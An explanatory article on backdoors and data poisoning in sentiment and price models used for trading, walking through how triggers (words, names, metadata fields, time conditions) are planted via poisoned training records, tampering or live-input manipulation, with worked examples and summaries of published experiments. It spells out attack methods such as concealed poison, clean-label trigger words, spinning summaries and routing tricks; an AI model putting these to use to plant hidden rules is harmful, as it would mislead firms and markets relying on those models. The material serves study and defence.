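# Hidden metadata triggers and time-delayed backdoors in sentiment and market data used by AI models

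## What are a backdoor, a trigger and metadata in a data feed?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that makes the model produce an attacker's chosen output when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. The model otherwise behaves normally. Research on backdoors goes back to 2017 and an attack called BadNets, in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes BadNets as the first backdoor planted by poisoning training data and lists later ones for audio, malware detection and text, including sentiment analysis.

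Sentiment models score how favourable a piece of text is. Trading firms run them on news headlines and combine the scores with models that forecast prices. Both kinds of model learn from records that other people supply. Once in use, they act on new records from outside, which arrive through a feed, a continuing supply of headlines, posts or prices. Every record in a feed carries metadata, which is information about the record rather than its message, such as its time, source or length. Whether metadata could work as a trigger depends first on which parts of a record reach the model.

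### One headline on its way to a trade

The inner workings of commercial trading systems are mostly secret. For *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a research system that trades ten large US stocks, and they described it in enough detail for a reader to follow a record through it. The record below and the company in it are invented. The layout follows Refinitiv's *Real-Time News* (2020), the user guide to a commercial feed of Reuters and other news. That feed has a field for the provider but not the author, so the record adds an author field, which web articles and social-media posts usually have.

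| Part of the record | Invented value | Kind | Does the sentiment model receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Harbour Foods lifts full-year profit forecast | Message | Yes |
| Timestamp | 12 March 2026, 13:05:22.140 UTC | Declared field | No; other code uses the date to group scores by day |
| Source | Example Newswire | Declared field | No |
| Author | J. Marsh | Declared field | No |
| Language | en | Declared field | No |
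| Ticker tag | HBF | Declared field | No; another model works out the company from the headline |
| Markup | None | Container property | Yes, if the parser leaves any in the headline |
| Character encoding | UTF-8, Latin letters only | Container property | Yes, through the characters themselves |
| Length | Six words | Derived property | Yes, implicitly |

The feed sends the record as compressed text, in several fragments if it is large. A parser joins the fragments, decompresses them and reads out the named fields. Much of the metadata is not passed on after this step. In *sentiment scores*, a thread opened by orieeeams on the developer forum of LSEG, Refinitiv's parent company, an administrator confirms that the standard call for fetching headlines returns only five fields: an index, the time of the version, the text, a story identifier and a source code. Rizvani and colleagues name the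 same call.

Next, a language model matches the headline to a company. The feed's own company tags are too loose for this purpose. Rizvani and colleagues give the case of a headline about a surge in Nvidia's shares that also came back in a search for Microsoft, because the article mentioned Microsoft further down. A second step scores the headline between −1 and 1, using FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text. The system averages the day's scores for each company and then averages the last seven daily values. Meanwhile an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, takes fifty days of opening, high, low and closing prices and trading volumes and forecasts the next day's price. The two signals meet in a weighted sum:

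combined signal = *w*ₚ × (forecast price change) + *w*ₙ × (seven-day sentiment)

The system buys above a threshold, sells short (bets on a fall) below the negative of that threshold, and holds cash in between. In a fourteen-month simulation, the price model alone returned 7.9% and the version with sentiment returned 19.22%, which is why an operator would want headlines in the system.

An invented example shows how one headline's score can affect a trade. Suppose the Harbour Foods headline scores 0.80 and two others that day score 0.20 and −0.10, for a daily mean of 0.30. If the six previous days each averaged 0.05, the seven-day average is about 0.086. With a forecast price rise of 1%, weights of 0.8 on price and 0.2 on sentiment, and a threshold of 0.02, the combined signal is about 0.025, and the system buys. If the Harbour Foods headline scores −0.80 instead, the combined signal falls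 to about 0.010 and the system does nothing. No set of headlines on that single day could make it sell short, because the daily mean would have to be below −1.28 and the scale ends at −1. An attacker who controls a model's output therefore does not automatically control the trade, and success rates measured on the model and on the system are different quantities.

### Three kinds of metadata

Declared fields are those that a person or program deliberately writes into the record. In Refinitiv's feed they include the creation time to the millisecond, the provider, a language code, topic codes, company identifiers and a message type that distinguishes alerts, updates and corrections.

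Container properties are the markup around a message and the encoding of its characters. Two headlines can look the same on a screen but differ in these properties. For example, one can use a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin letter that looks identical, or its markup can hide a clause from human readers while a parser still passes it on.

Derived properties are those a program has to work out from the data because nobody recorded them. Examples are a text's length, the order in which records arrive, the pattern of missing values, and the format of numbers ("5.4 mln" or "5,400,000").

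Only declared fields are metadata in the ordinary sense. Container and derived properties are metadata in a broader sense, which the news-data industry often uses. *Structure and Content of News Data*, a handbook appendix on a commercial news product, counts eighty-two "metadata fields", including the timestamp, the source, the size of the item and the position of a company's first mention. LSEG's *News Services* describes a feed that adds computed values to the metadata, such as tone, similarity to earlier news and the number of recent mentions. A property that the vendor derives is therefore a declared field by the time the customer receives it.

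Some kinds of metadata are easier to keep from a model than others. A developer can drop the author field with one line of code, but a language model cannot read a headline without also receiving its characters and length. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used input length alone as a trigger. The same information can also appear in more than one kind of metadata. In the sample record in Refinitiv's guide, the company's code appears in the list of subjects and again, in angle brackets, at the end of the headline. Reuters puts words such as "UPDATE 1" or "CORRECTED" at the front of revised headlines, which repeats what the message-type field states. A developer who discards those fields but keeps the raw headline has not fully removed the information.

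### The two conditions of a backdoor

Write *x* for everything a model receives about one record, *y* for the correct output and *f* for the trained model. Let *T*(*x*, *t*) be the same input after someone has put the trigger *t* into it. In the notation of Wen and colleagues, a backdoored model meets two conditions:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *y* for clean inputs

*f*(*T*(*x*, *t*)) = *y*_target for triggered inputs

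The payload is the behaviour that the trigger activates, here the output *y*_target. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example from outside finance. A language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts a fixed two-word phrase before the question and rewrites the answer to agree with the user. The trained model then corrects mistaken users unless the phrase is present. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the user even when the user is wrong is the payload.

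A backdoor can respond only to what is in the model's input, *x*. Two copies of the Harbour Foods headline, one stamped 09:00 and the other 15:00, are the same *x* to the sentiment model in the table, so with fixed weights and no randomness it gives both the same score. A backdoor in that model could depend on the headline's characters or length, but not on its timestamp or author, because neither enters the model. If the developer pasted the source and date into the text before scoring, those would become possible triggers too. The same reasoning applies separately to each model in the system. The company-matching model receives the headline, while the price model receives five numbers a day and no text.

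Two measurements correspond to the two conditions. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker's intended effect occurs, and here the details of counting matter. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) writes the pair as probabilities:

clean accuracy = P[*f*(*x*) = *y*]

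attack success rate = P[*f*(*T*(*x*, *t*)) = *y*_target, given that *y* ≠ *y*_target]

The restriction at the end of the second line excludes inputs that already belong to the target class. If the target is "positive" and 400 of 1,000 test headlines are positive, a perfectly accurate model that ignores the trigger would still label those 400 positive. Counting all 1,000 headlines would give the attack a 40% success rate, while excluding the 400 gives the correct rate of zero. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) applies the same restriction to text. Other studies define success to suit their payload. Khilar, for example, uses the fraction of triggered prompts on which the model follows the user's wrong suggestion. With a continuous sentiment score, researchers also have to decide how far the score must move to count as a success.

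An attacker wants both numbers high. Khilar's clean models and well-hidden backdoored models both answer about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, and a backdoor that lowered this figure would alert the owner. Clean accuracy by itself is no evidence that a model is safe, because a test set without the trigger checks only how the model behaves on ordinary questions.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) defines the poisoning rate as the number of poisoned records divided by the number of all records in the training set, including the poisoned ones. If an attacker adds 100 poisoned records to 9,900 clean ones, the rate is 1%.

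### Three routes of attack

A wrong sentiment score on a strange-looking headline can have quite different causes. What separates them is who acted, when, and with what access.

| Route | Who acts | When | Access needed | Hidden rule in the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data poisoning | A supplier of records, or anyone whose posts or pages a developer collects | Before or during training | Some training records | Yes |
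| Tampering with the model | Someone who trains, adapts, hosts or distributes it | During training, or between training and use | Weights, model files or training code | Yes |
| Live-input manipulation | A rogue editor, an interceptor on the line, or the feed's vendor | After deployment | The records the model is about to read | No |

Data poisoning requires the least access to the model. In the set-up of Wen and colleagues, the attacker is a data provider who slips a small number of samples into the training set but does not control the training procedure or the weights. The model's owner then unknowingly trains the model on those samples. The attacker may or may not control the labels, which are the correct answers attached to the records. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) calls poisoning that replaces the true label "dirty-label" and poisoning that keeps it "clean-label". A newswire whose customers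 assign their own sentiment labels could carry out only clean-label poisoning.

Tampering requires more access, because the attacker has to reach the model or the process that produces it. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) treats control over the training procedure and direct changes to a pretrained model as a more complex threat than the common one of poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues also include changes to source code, such as the code of open-source libraries that training software relies on. Checking the training data does not protect against tampering, because the data may be clean.

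Live-input manipulation does not change the model. The attacker whom Rizvani and colleagues study can change headlines about one stock on one day, but cannot retrain models or alter prices. Any successful attack exploits a weakness that the model, or the parser in front of it, already had. Testing the same altered headline on a model of trusted origin helps distinguish this kind of attack from a backdoor. If the headline also misleads the trusted model, the alteration alone is probably enough to explain the error. If it misleads only the suspect model, a backdoor is plausible, though two models without backdoors can also disagree about a headline.

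Someone who plants a backdoor usually has to act twice, first to plant the rule and later to deliver the trigger. The second step is unnecessary if the trigger occurs without the attacker's help. Wen and colleagues describe a case in which the attacker poisons the training data and never touches the deployed model's inputs, because ordinary use eventually produces the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that "require both training and testing data control", which is therefore too strong as a general rule.

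### Time bombs

A time bomb is a backdoor of this self-supplying kind: its condition concerns time or accumulated state, and it stays inactive until a date, a count or some built-up quantity reaches a set value. If *c*(*x*) is the date or count as the model can read it from its input, and *c*\* is the set value, the two conditions become:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *y* while *c*(*x*) < *c*\*

*f*(*x*) = *y*_target once *c*(*x*) ≥ *c*\*

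The second line can become true without anyone editing a record. Tests run before the set value is reached can all pass, with accurate results, unless the tester also gives the model inputs beyond that value.

An attacker who alters a headline on a carefully chosen day has not built a time bomb, because the attacker chooses the timing and the model contains no rule about it. A model's weights are fixed numbers and include no clock, so the date has to come from the input, either in a field or in the wording of the news. A time bomb that relies on a count needs somewhere to keep it. FinBERT scores one headline at a time and carries nothing over to the next, so it cannot keep a count, whereas the price model receives fifty days of history at every step. Program code shipped with a model has neither restriction, since it could read the computer's clock or keep a tally.

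## How do poisoned training records plant a hidden rule in a sentiment model?

A sentiment model learns a planted rule the same way it learns that "profit warning" is bad news. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the labels on the training records. Any feature that helps predict the label can reduce the loss, whether it is a meaningful phrase or an odd tag that an attacker added. The attacker only needs to supply enough records in which the tag and the chosen label always occur together.

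Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, work out the effect of one such record on a very simple classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. In words, their result is:

change in the trigger's weight ∝ (times the trigger occurs in the record) × (probability the model gives to the label the record does not have)

Training on a poisoned record pushes the weight of every word in it, including the tag, toward the attacker's label. An ordinary word such as "profit" also occurs in thousands of clean headlines, which push its weight back to roughly where it was. But a rare tag appears in almost no clean records, so its weight keeps moving until the tag alone is enough to predict the attacker's label. The model's error on the poisoned records is then close to zero, so the pushing stops.

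### A worked example with naive Bayes

The size of the effect is easiest to see in a naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each feature occurs with each label and treats the features as independent. Suppose a developer has 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative clean headlines, none of which carries a certain tag. An attacker supplies 50 more records that all carry the tag and a negative label, for a poisoning rate of about 0.5%. The classifier uses add-one smoothing, which means that it adds one to every count so that a feature it has never met with some label does not get a probability of exactly zero:

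P(tag | negative) = (50 + 1) / (5,050 + 2) ≈ 0.0101

P(tag | positive) = (0 + 1) / (5,000 + 2) ≈ 0.0002

The first number is about 50 times the second. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the tag indicates "negative". Naive Bayes adds up the logarithms of such ratios, so the tag contributes about 3.9, the natural logarithm of 50.

If the words of a headline add up to +3 log-odds in favour of "positive", where zero means that both labels are equally likely, the classifier gives the headline a 95% probability of being positive. Attaching the tag lowers the total to 3 − 3.9 = −0.9 and the probability to about 28%, so the classifier calls the headline negative. Twenty poisoned records would have been just enough to flip this headline, but one that starts at +5 would take about 150, because the tag's effect grows only with the logarithm of the number of poisoned records.

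Headlines without the tag keep almost the same scores. The 50 extra records make "negative" slightly more common overall, which lowers every headline's score by 0.01, but the absence of the tag now counts as slight evidence for "positive", which raises the score by 0.01. The words in the poisoned records also shift a few other counts by small amounts. Accuracy on a test set of ordinary headlines would therefore barely change.

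The attack depends on the tag being rare in clean data. If ten of the clean headlines had also carried it, five positive and five negative, the likelihood ratio would be about 9 instead of 50. The same headline's score would then fall only to +0.8, so it would still be classified as positive despite the fifty poisoned records.

The example is heavily simplified. Naive Bayes ignores word order and cannot learn that two features matter only in combination. It starts with no knowledge of language, whereas FinBERT and similar models are trained on a large amount of text before they are trained on sentiment. It counts each record once, while a neural network goes through the data several times and may learn common patterns long before rare ones. The tag's count is the same whether the attacker's 50 headlines are really negative or are positive headlines with a false label, although the false label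 has the larger effect in the formula of Wan and colleagues. The example also applies only if the tag reaches the model, which is a separate question for metadata. The figures 50 and 3.9 illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for a real system.

### Words and phrases as triggers

Researchers have tested the mechanism on real sentiment models mainly with triggers made of words. *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, a 2020 paper by Chan, Tay and colleagues, describes an attack on a classifier built on BERT, the language model from which FinBERT descends. Poisoned records made up 1% of the training data. When an input carried the attack's machine-generated signature, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen class more than 80% of the time. The attacker has to process every input meant to set off the backdoor.

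An attacker does not have to insert the trigger into new text if it is a phrase that other people already write. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) used the film title "James Bond: No Time to Die". They took the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a training set of 67,439 labelled extracts from film reviews, and added 50 negative sentences about the film labelled "positive", a poisoning rate of 0.07%. They then trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and tested it on 100 negative sentences in which the title replaced the main noun phrase. The model labelled all 100 positive. It did the same for two other phrases, including "this talentless actor", which is itself insulting. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8% to 94.7%.

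A developer who noticed the odd treatment of the film could search the training data for its title and delete the 50 sentences. Wallace and colleagues therefore also built poison that does not contain any part of the trigger phrase. Formally, the attacker looks for the set of records *D*_poison that minimises

*L*_adv(θ\*), where θ\* = argmin over θ of *L*_train(*D*_clean ∪ *D*_poison; θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, *L*_train is the ordinary training loss, and *L*_adv measures how far the trained model is from mislabelling sentences with the trigger. Solving this exactly would require a full training run for every candidate sentence. The researchers instead approximated each run with a single training step. They used this approximation to replace the words of each poison sentence one at a time, until none of the title's words remained.

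With 50 of these concealed records, the model labelled 49% of the negative test sentences about the film as positive, compared with 100% for the open version. The concealed records are barely English, so a careful reader might spot them. Wallace and colleagues tested them on newly trained copies of the same type of model, so their experiment does not show whether the records would work against a different type.

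In a news feed, the natural equivalent of the film title is a company's name, because every journalist who wrote about the company would supply the trigger. However, the Stanford dataset dates from 2013, years before the film, so it contained no clean reviews of the film to offset the poisoned records. Clean headlines about a large listed company are plentiful, and most are correctly labelled. If the naive Bayes example is a guide, an attacker would need far more records to turn that company's name into a trigger than to do so with the name of a newly listed firm.

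#### Poison with correct labels

Gupta, Yan and Ren (2022), in *BITE*, studied clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker keeps the true labels and only edits the wording. They measure how strongly a word *w* goes together with the target label by a z-score:

*z*(*w*) = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *f*)

In this formula *p*₀ is the share of all training records that have the target label, *f* is the number of records that contain the word, and *p̂* is the share of those *f* records that have the target label. The tag in the naive Bayes example occurs in 50 records, all of them negative, while about half of all records are negative, so its z-score is about 7. Gupta and colleagues give a whole group of everyday words a milder form of the same imbalance. A language model suggests words that would fit naturally into sentences with the target label. A program picks the word whose z-score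 it can raise most, makes the edits, and moves on to the next word. In their illustration, the list of trigger words begins with "just", "really" and "and". (A defender can compute the same score.)

The researchers poisoned about 69 positive sentences, or 1% of a set of 6,920 film-review sentences. To attack a negative sentence, they rewrote it to include as many of the trigger words as would fit, making at most about one edit for every three words. BERT labelled 62.8% of the rewritten sentences positive. Two earlier methods that also keep the labels correct reached 17.0% using a Bible-like style as the trigger and 30.9% using an unusual sentence structure. Accuracy on clean sentences stayed at about 92%.

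The 62.8% success rate requires the attacker to know the word counts of the whole training set. An attacker who knew only the records he contributed reached 32.3%. Human raters also gave the method 0.78 for keeping a sentence's original sentiment, so some of the successes may be sentences whose sentiment really had changed. The attacker also needs control of the live text, which someone who writes press releases has but someone who only sells training data does not.

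#### Poison that spreads to other tasks

Many firms now score sentiment by instructing a general language model. Such models go through instruction tuning, which trains them on many tasks, each phrased as a request. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes this stage as susceptible to poisoning, especially when the examples come from human annotators or open datasets. Wan and colleagues tested how far the effects of poisoned examples spread to tasks that contained none.

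Researchers tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half concerning sentiment and half toxic language. They added poisoned examples to five of the ten datasets to teach the models to associate "James Bond" with a favourable label. They then inserted the name into unfavourable texts from thirteen other tasks, including product reviews, food reviews and hate speech detection, and measured how often a model labelled those texts favourable. With 100 falsely labelled examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model did so in 92.8% of cases.

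With 100 correctly labelled examples, the rate was 55.6%, and 400 such examples raised it only to 77.6%. This fits the formula for the trigger's weight, in which a larger error produces a larger correction. A false label makes the model's error large, while a favourable text with a favourable label produces little error because the model already tends to predict that label. The researchers picked favourable texts that a model tended to misclassify, which makes the correction as large as possible with correct labels.

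The model also learned the hidden rule more slowly than the ordinary task. After two passes through the data, its accuracy on clean examples was already within 4.5% of its final value, but the falsely labelled poison worked in only 21.4% of cases, compared with 92.8% after ten passes. Larger models were easier to poison in this test, with the 3-billion-parameter model showing more than double the success rate of the 770-million-parameter one. However, Wan and colleagues found that the 11-billion-parameter model was more resistant when the poison was designed to cause nonsense output on any task, so larger models are not always easier to poison.

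### Several triggers in one model

An attacker may want more than one trigger, such as one for each of several companies. In the naive Bayes example, each tag has its own count and likelihood ratio, so a second tag would not affect the first. This independence was less obvious in a neural network, where all triggers share the same weights.

Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, repeated the set-up of Wan and colleagues with three newer models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They used three two-word names as triggers, each with 150 falsely labelled examples, or about 3% of the training data, which is a fairly large share. A trigger succeeded when the model gave the attacker's label to a test text containing the name. On LLaMA 3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, "James Bond" succeeded in 89.5% of cases when it was the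 only trigger and in 88.2% when the model had learned all three. The other names and models showed differences of similar size.

The researchers also inserted a name that they had never used as a trigger, and the models gave the attacker's label in about 20% of cases. Ordinary mistakes therefore account for part of any success rate in this set-up, so 20% is the fair baseline for the 89% figure.

Adding similar triggers made the model more likely to respond to part of a trigger. A model trained on "James Bond" alone gave the attacker's label in 42.7% of cases when the text contained only "James". This rose to 70.9% when the researchers added other triggers whose words have similar internal representations in the model, such as "Jim Bar", but was 43.0% when they added less similar ones. Swapping the order to "Bond James" weakened the effect considerably. A neural network can thus learn a rule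 for which part of the trigger may suffice but word order still matters, which naive Bayes cannot represent. Partial matching is a drawback for an attacker, because a backdoor that reacts to "James" will also react to people who have nothing to do with the target, and somebody may notice.

### Spinning

All of the payloads so far are wrong labels, which a person who reads the headline can recognise as wrong. Bias in generated text is harder to spot, because an article has many acceptable summaries and a model that always picks a favourable one has not made a clear mistake. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, describe an attack they call "spinning", in which the model writes normally until a chosen name appears, then writes text that still fits the context but has the tone the attacker wants.

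Poisoned records are an awkward way to teach this, because the attacker needs a plausible and slanted summary for each one. Wallace and colleagues had already found tone harder to control than labels. They trained a model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, and it began to write negative sentences about the iPhone only after they had added at least 50 poisoned ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided the difficulty by changing the training procedure itself, which makes their main attack a case of tampering with the model rather than of data poisoning. During training, a second, fixed model judges the tone of the summaries, and the loss combines four terms:

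loss = α·*A*(*x*) + (1 − α)·*S*(*x*\*) + (1/*c*)·[α·*A*(*x*\*) + (1 − α)·*S̄*(*x*)]

*A* is the usual loss for inaccurate summaries, *S* is a loss for lacking the attacker's tone, and *S̄* is a loss for lacking the opposite tone. *x* is an ordinary article, and *x*\* is the same article with the chosen name in it. The first two terms train the model to summarize ordinary articles accurately and to add the slant when the name is present. The two terms in brackets keep the slanted summaries accurate and keep the slant out of summaries of other articles. The researchers divide these two terms by *c* to give them less weight. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and tone.

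The researchers applied this to a model that summarises BBC news articles. The sentiment classifier used in the training classified 41.2% of the original model's summaries as positive. For the spun model, the share was 65.3% when the name was present and 40.3% when it was not. A standard score for word overlap with human-written summaries fell only from 41.7 to 40.2, though this score does not measure whether a summary is true. The name made positive summaries more common on average, but many articles that mention it still get a summary that is not positive.

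An attacker can use a spun model to produce poisoned records, which are hard to write by hand. The attacker runs the model on articles that contain the name, keeps the summaries that do well on both accuracy and tone, and publishes each article with its summary as training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the slant can pass to other people's models through this kind of supply chain.

A trading system might use one model to summarize articles and another to score the summaries. If the first model has been poisoned to slant its summaries favorably, the second can score every summary correctly and still produce inflated scores for the articles. Testing only the scoring model would not reveal the problem.

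### A count or a percentage?

Security discussions often measure an attack's difficulty by its poisoning rate, the percentage of training records that are poisoned. If an attack needs 1% of the records, an attacker must poison ten times as many when the dataset is ten times as large. The sentiment experiments above do not show whether attacks need a fixed percentage. Wallace and colleagues succeeded with 0.07% and Sivapiromrat and colleagues with 3%, but they used different models and tests. Gupta and colleagues found that attacks worked better with more poisoned records, but they kept the dataset size fixed, so the number and percentage of poisoned records rose together.

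Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data by holding the number fixed while the clean data grew. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model read about twenty tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also trained some models on more or less text, and did every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

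The attack was meant to make a model write gibberish after seeing a trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is unpredictable, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model.

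Results were similar for fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a finished model to a task. This stage is closer to how firms build sentiment models. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on question-and-answer pairs, some of which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The model switched language in more than 80% of triggered answers with between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 pairs in all. But the number required also depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. On the smallest dataset, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered that rate.

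The naive Bayes example behaves the same way, which suggests one reason for the result. If the developer has 100,000 clean headlines instead of 10,000 and none carries the tag, the poisoning rate falls to 0.05%, but the likelihood ratio stays at about 50 because the extra headlines provide almost no information about the tag.

The number 250 may not hold for sentiment models. Souly and colleagues did not test a sentiment payload, and they write that more complex behaviour may need more data. Gibberish is also a crude effect that a user would notice at once. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, while FinBERT, with roughly 110 million, is smaller than any model they trained from scratch.

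The backdoors were also not very durable. When the researchers further trained one of their language-switching models to answer in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The backdoor also nearly disappeared when they placed all the poison at the start of fine-tuning and followed it with a large amount of clean data. They say they have not demonstrated a complete attack that survives a realistic training process. A firm that downloads a general model and fine-tunes it on its own clean headlines may therefore remove such a backdoor without knowing it was there. If the fine-tuning headlines are themselves poisoned, however, no later training stage follows that could remove the backdoor.

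The effect of poisoning also depends on how often the trigger occurs in clean data. Souly and colleagues used strings that ordinary text hardly ever contains. Suppose instead that one clean headline in a thousand carries the tag, evenly split between positive and negative. With 10,000 clean headlines, 50 poisoned records give a likelihood ratio of about 9. With 100,000, the ratio is only 2, and the headline that started at +3 ends at +2.3. The extra clean data protects the model here because it includes more tagged headlines that contradict the poisoned records, so the percentage of poisoned records predicts the effect better than their number does.

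An attacker can add enough poisoned records to outweigh the honest headlines that contradict the hidden rule, but the model will then misclassify honest headlines that carry the tag. Khilar cites a theoretical result that the unavoidable loss of accuracy on clean data grows with the trigger's frequency in that data. A common value, such as the name of a large newswire, would thus reduce accuracy more than a value that the feed almost never contains.

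## Can metadata serve as the trigger?

A metadata field can trigger a backdoor only if it changes what some model receives. A program can do this by writing the field into the model's text, supplying it as a separate column of numbers, or using it to decide which model gets the record. Rizvani and colleagues' system doesn't use the source or author in any of these ways, but a developer might well want to, because the same profit forecast is more believable from an established newswire than from an anonymous blog.

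### Three paths into a model

Suppose the developer replaces FinBERT with a general language model and puts the fields of the sample record in front of its headline:

*Source: Example Newswire. Author: J. Marsh. Date: 12 March 2026. Headline: Harbour Foods lifts full-year profit forecast.*

The newswire's name is now ordinary text, so an attacker could use it as a trigger, just as Wallace and colleagues used a film title in their experiment.

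In the column path, the model receives a row of numbers. The row for the sample record might hold the headline's sentiment score (0.80), the hour of publication (13.09) and the number of words (6). A source is a name, not a number, so programs usually give each known source its own column, which holds 1 if the record came from that source and 0 otherwise.

A model's type limits which rules it can learn from these columns. A linear model multiplies each column by a single weight and adds the results. It can learn a large negative weight for one newswire, but its score can only rise or only fall as the hour increases, so it cannot single out records from 13:05. A decision tree can isolate them with two tests in a row, "hour at least 13.08" and "hour below 13.10".

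In the routing path, the field never enters a model. If *m* is the record's metadata, *x* its text and *r* the rule that picks a model, the system's output is

output = *f*ᵣ₍ₘ₎(*x*)

The language code "en" sends the sample record to an English model. If someone changes the code to "de", a German model receives the English headline. Suppose an attacker has trained the German model to score German text normally but to score all English text as strongly positive. English text is then the trigger, and the false language code routes it to the German model. Both models would pass tests in their own languages. If the German model has no backdoor, a false language code may still produce a poor score, but that is live-input manipulation.

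### Do models make use of source tags?

Research on making training more efficient provides good evidence that language models learn from such fields. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used a method they call MeCo. For the first 90% of training, they put the web address of each document's source, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the document. They left the addresses out of the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

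A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues had the resources to run each experiment only once, so a one-point difference is weak evidence by itself, but they found an improvement at all four model sizes and with all three collections of web text they tried.

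When the researchers replaced each address with a random string, the average was again 56.7%, so the model apparently only needed a mark that showed which documents belonged together. An attacker's tag only has to do the same for a group of records that share a label.

After training, a web address placed before a question could also change the MeCo model's answers, even though nobody had planted a backdoor in it. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when they followed the address of a trivia website, but only 53.6% of the same questions when they followed the address of a message board known for offensive content.

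Most of this sensitivity seems to come from training with the field. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable address for each of the ten tests, which raised the MeCo model's average by 0.5 points but the ordinary model's by only 0.1. Source names may therefore have little influence on a model that receives them only during scoring. One exception is that the Wikipedia address made both models' text less toxic.

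The MeCo model was still sensitive to addresses after training on a final 16 billion tokens with no added addresses. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that a large amount of clean data at the end of fine-tuning nearly removed their backdoor. One possible reason for the difference is that every document had an address for most of MeCo's training, while only a small number of poisoned records contained Souly and colleagues' trigger.

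Source fields also tend to contain many rare values, which are the easiest to turn into triggers. In the web text that Gao and colleagues used, 98% of addresses had about 100 documents or fewer, while the other 2% accounted for 65% of the text. A developer can replace every rare source with the word "unknown", so that a poisoned source shares its tag with many clean records. Gao and colleagues tried this replacement for a different purpose and found that it reduced MeCo's advantage.

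They also describe an earlier experiment in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on a mixture of invented biographies and unrelated text. The models memorised more of the biographies when a special token came before each one. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the models identify a high-quality source. Their data had only two artificial sources, which is much simpler than the web or a news archive.

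### Header fields in program files

Malware detection is the closest parallel to a poisoned news feed. Security firms train classifiers on programs that anyone can submit to shared services, where several antivirus programs label them. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who submits harmless programs that contain a trigger. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, so this is clean-label poisoning. The classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless files, and the attacker then puts the same trigger into malware.

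The training set held 600,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, each described by 2,351 numerical features. The researchers chose a trigger using SHAP, a method that estimates how far each feature pushes a classifier towards one answer or the other. They picked influential features and gave each a value that already occurred in harmless files.

Success was measured on triggered malware that a clean classifier had recognised. With eight freely chosen columns and 6,000 poisoned files, or 1% of the training set, the attack got more than 97% of this malware past a classifier built from decision trees. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

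A real attacker cannot set most of the 2,351 numbers by editing a file. The researchers found seventeen that they could set, including the timestamp in the file's header, the version of the linker (a tool that assembles the finished program), the file size and the number of web addresses in the file. In one set of tests, the strongest attack using these seventeen, with 1% of the data poisoned, reduced the share of triggered malware that the tree-based classifier recognised to about 56%. With 2% poisoned, the attack was about as strong as it had been when the trigger could use any of the numbers.

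The trigger combined all seventeen values, so the experiment does not show whether the timestamp alone would have worked. The rarity of the combination mattered here too. When Severi and colleagues used values that already occurred together in harmless files, the classifier still recognised 83% of the triggered malware.

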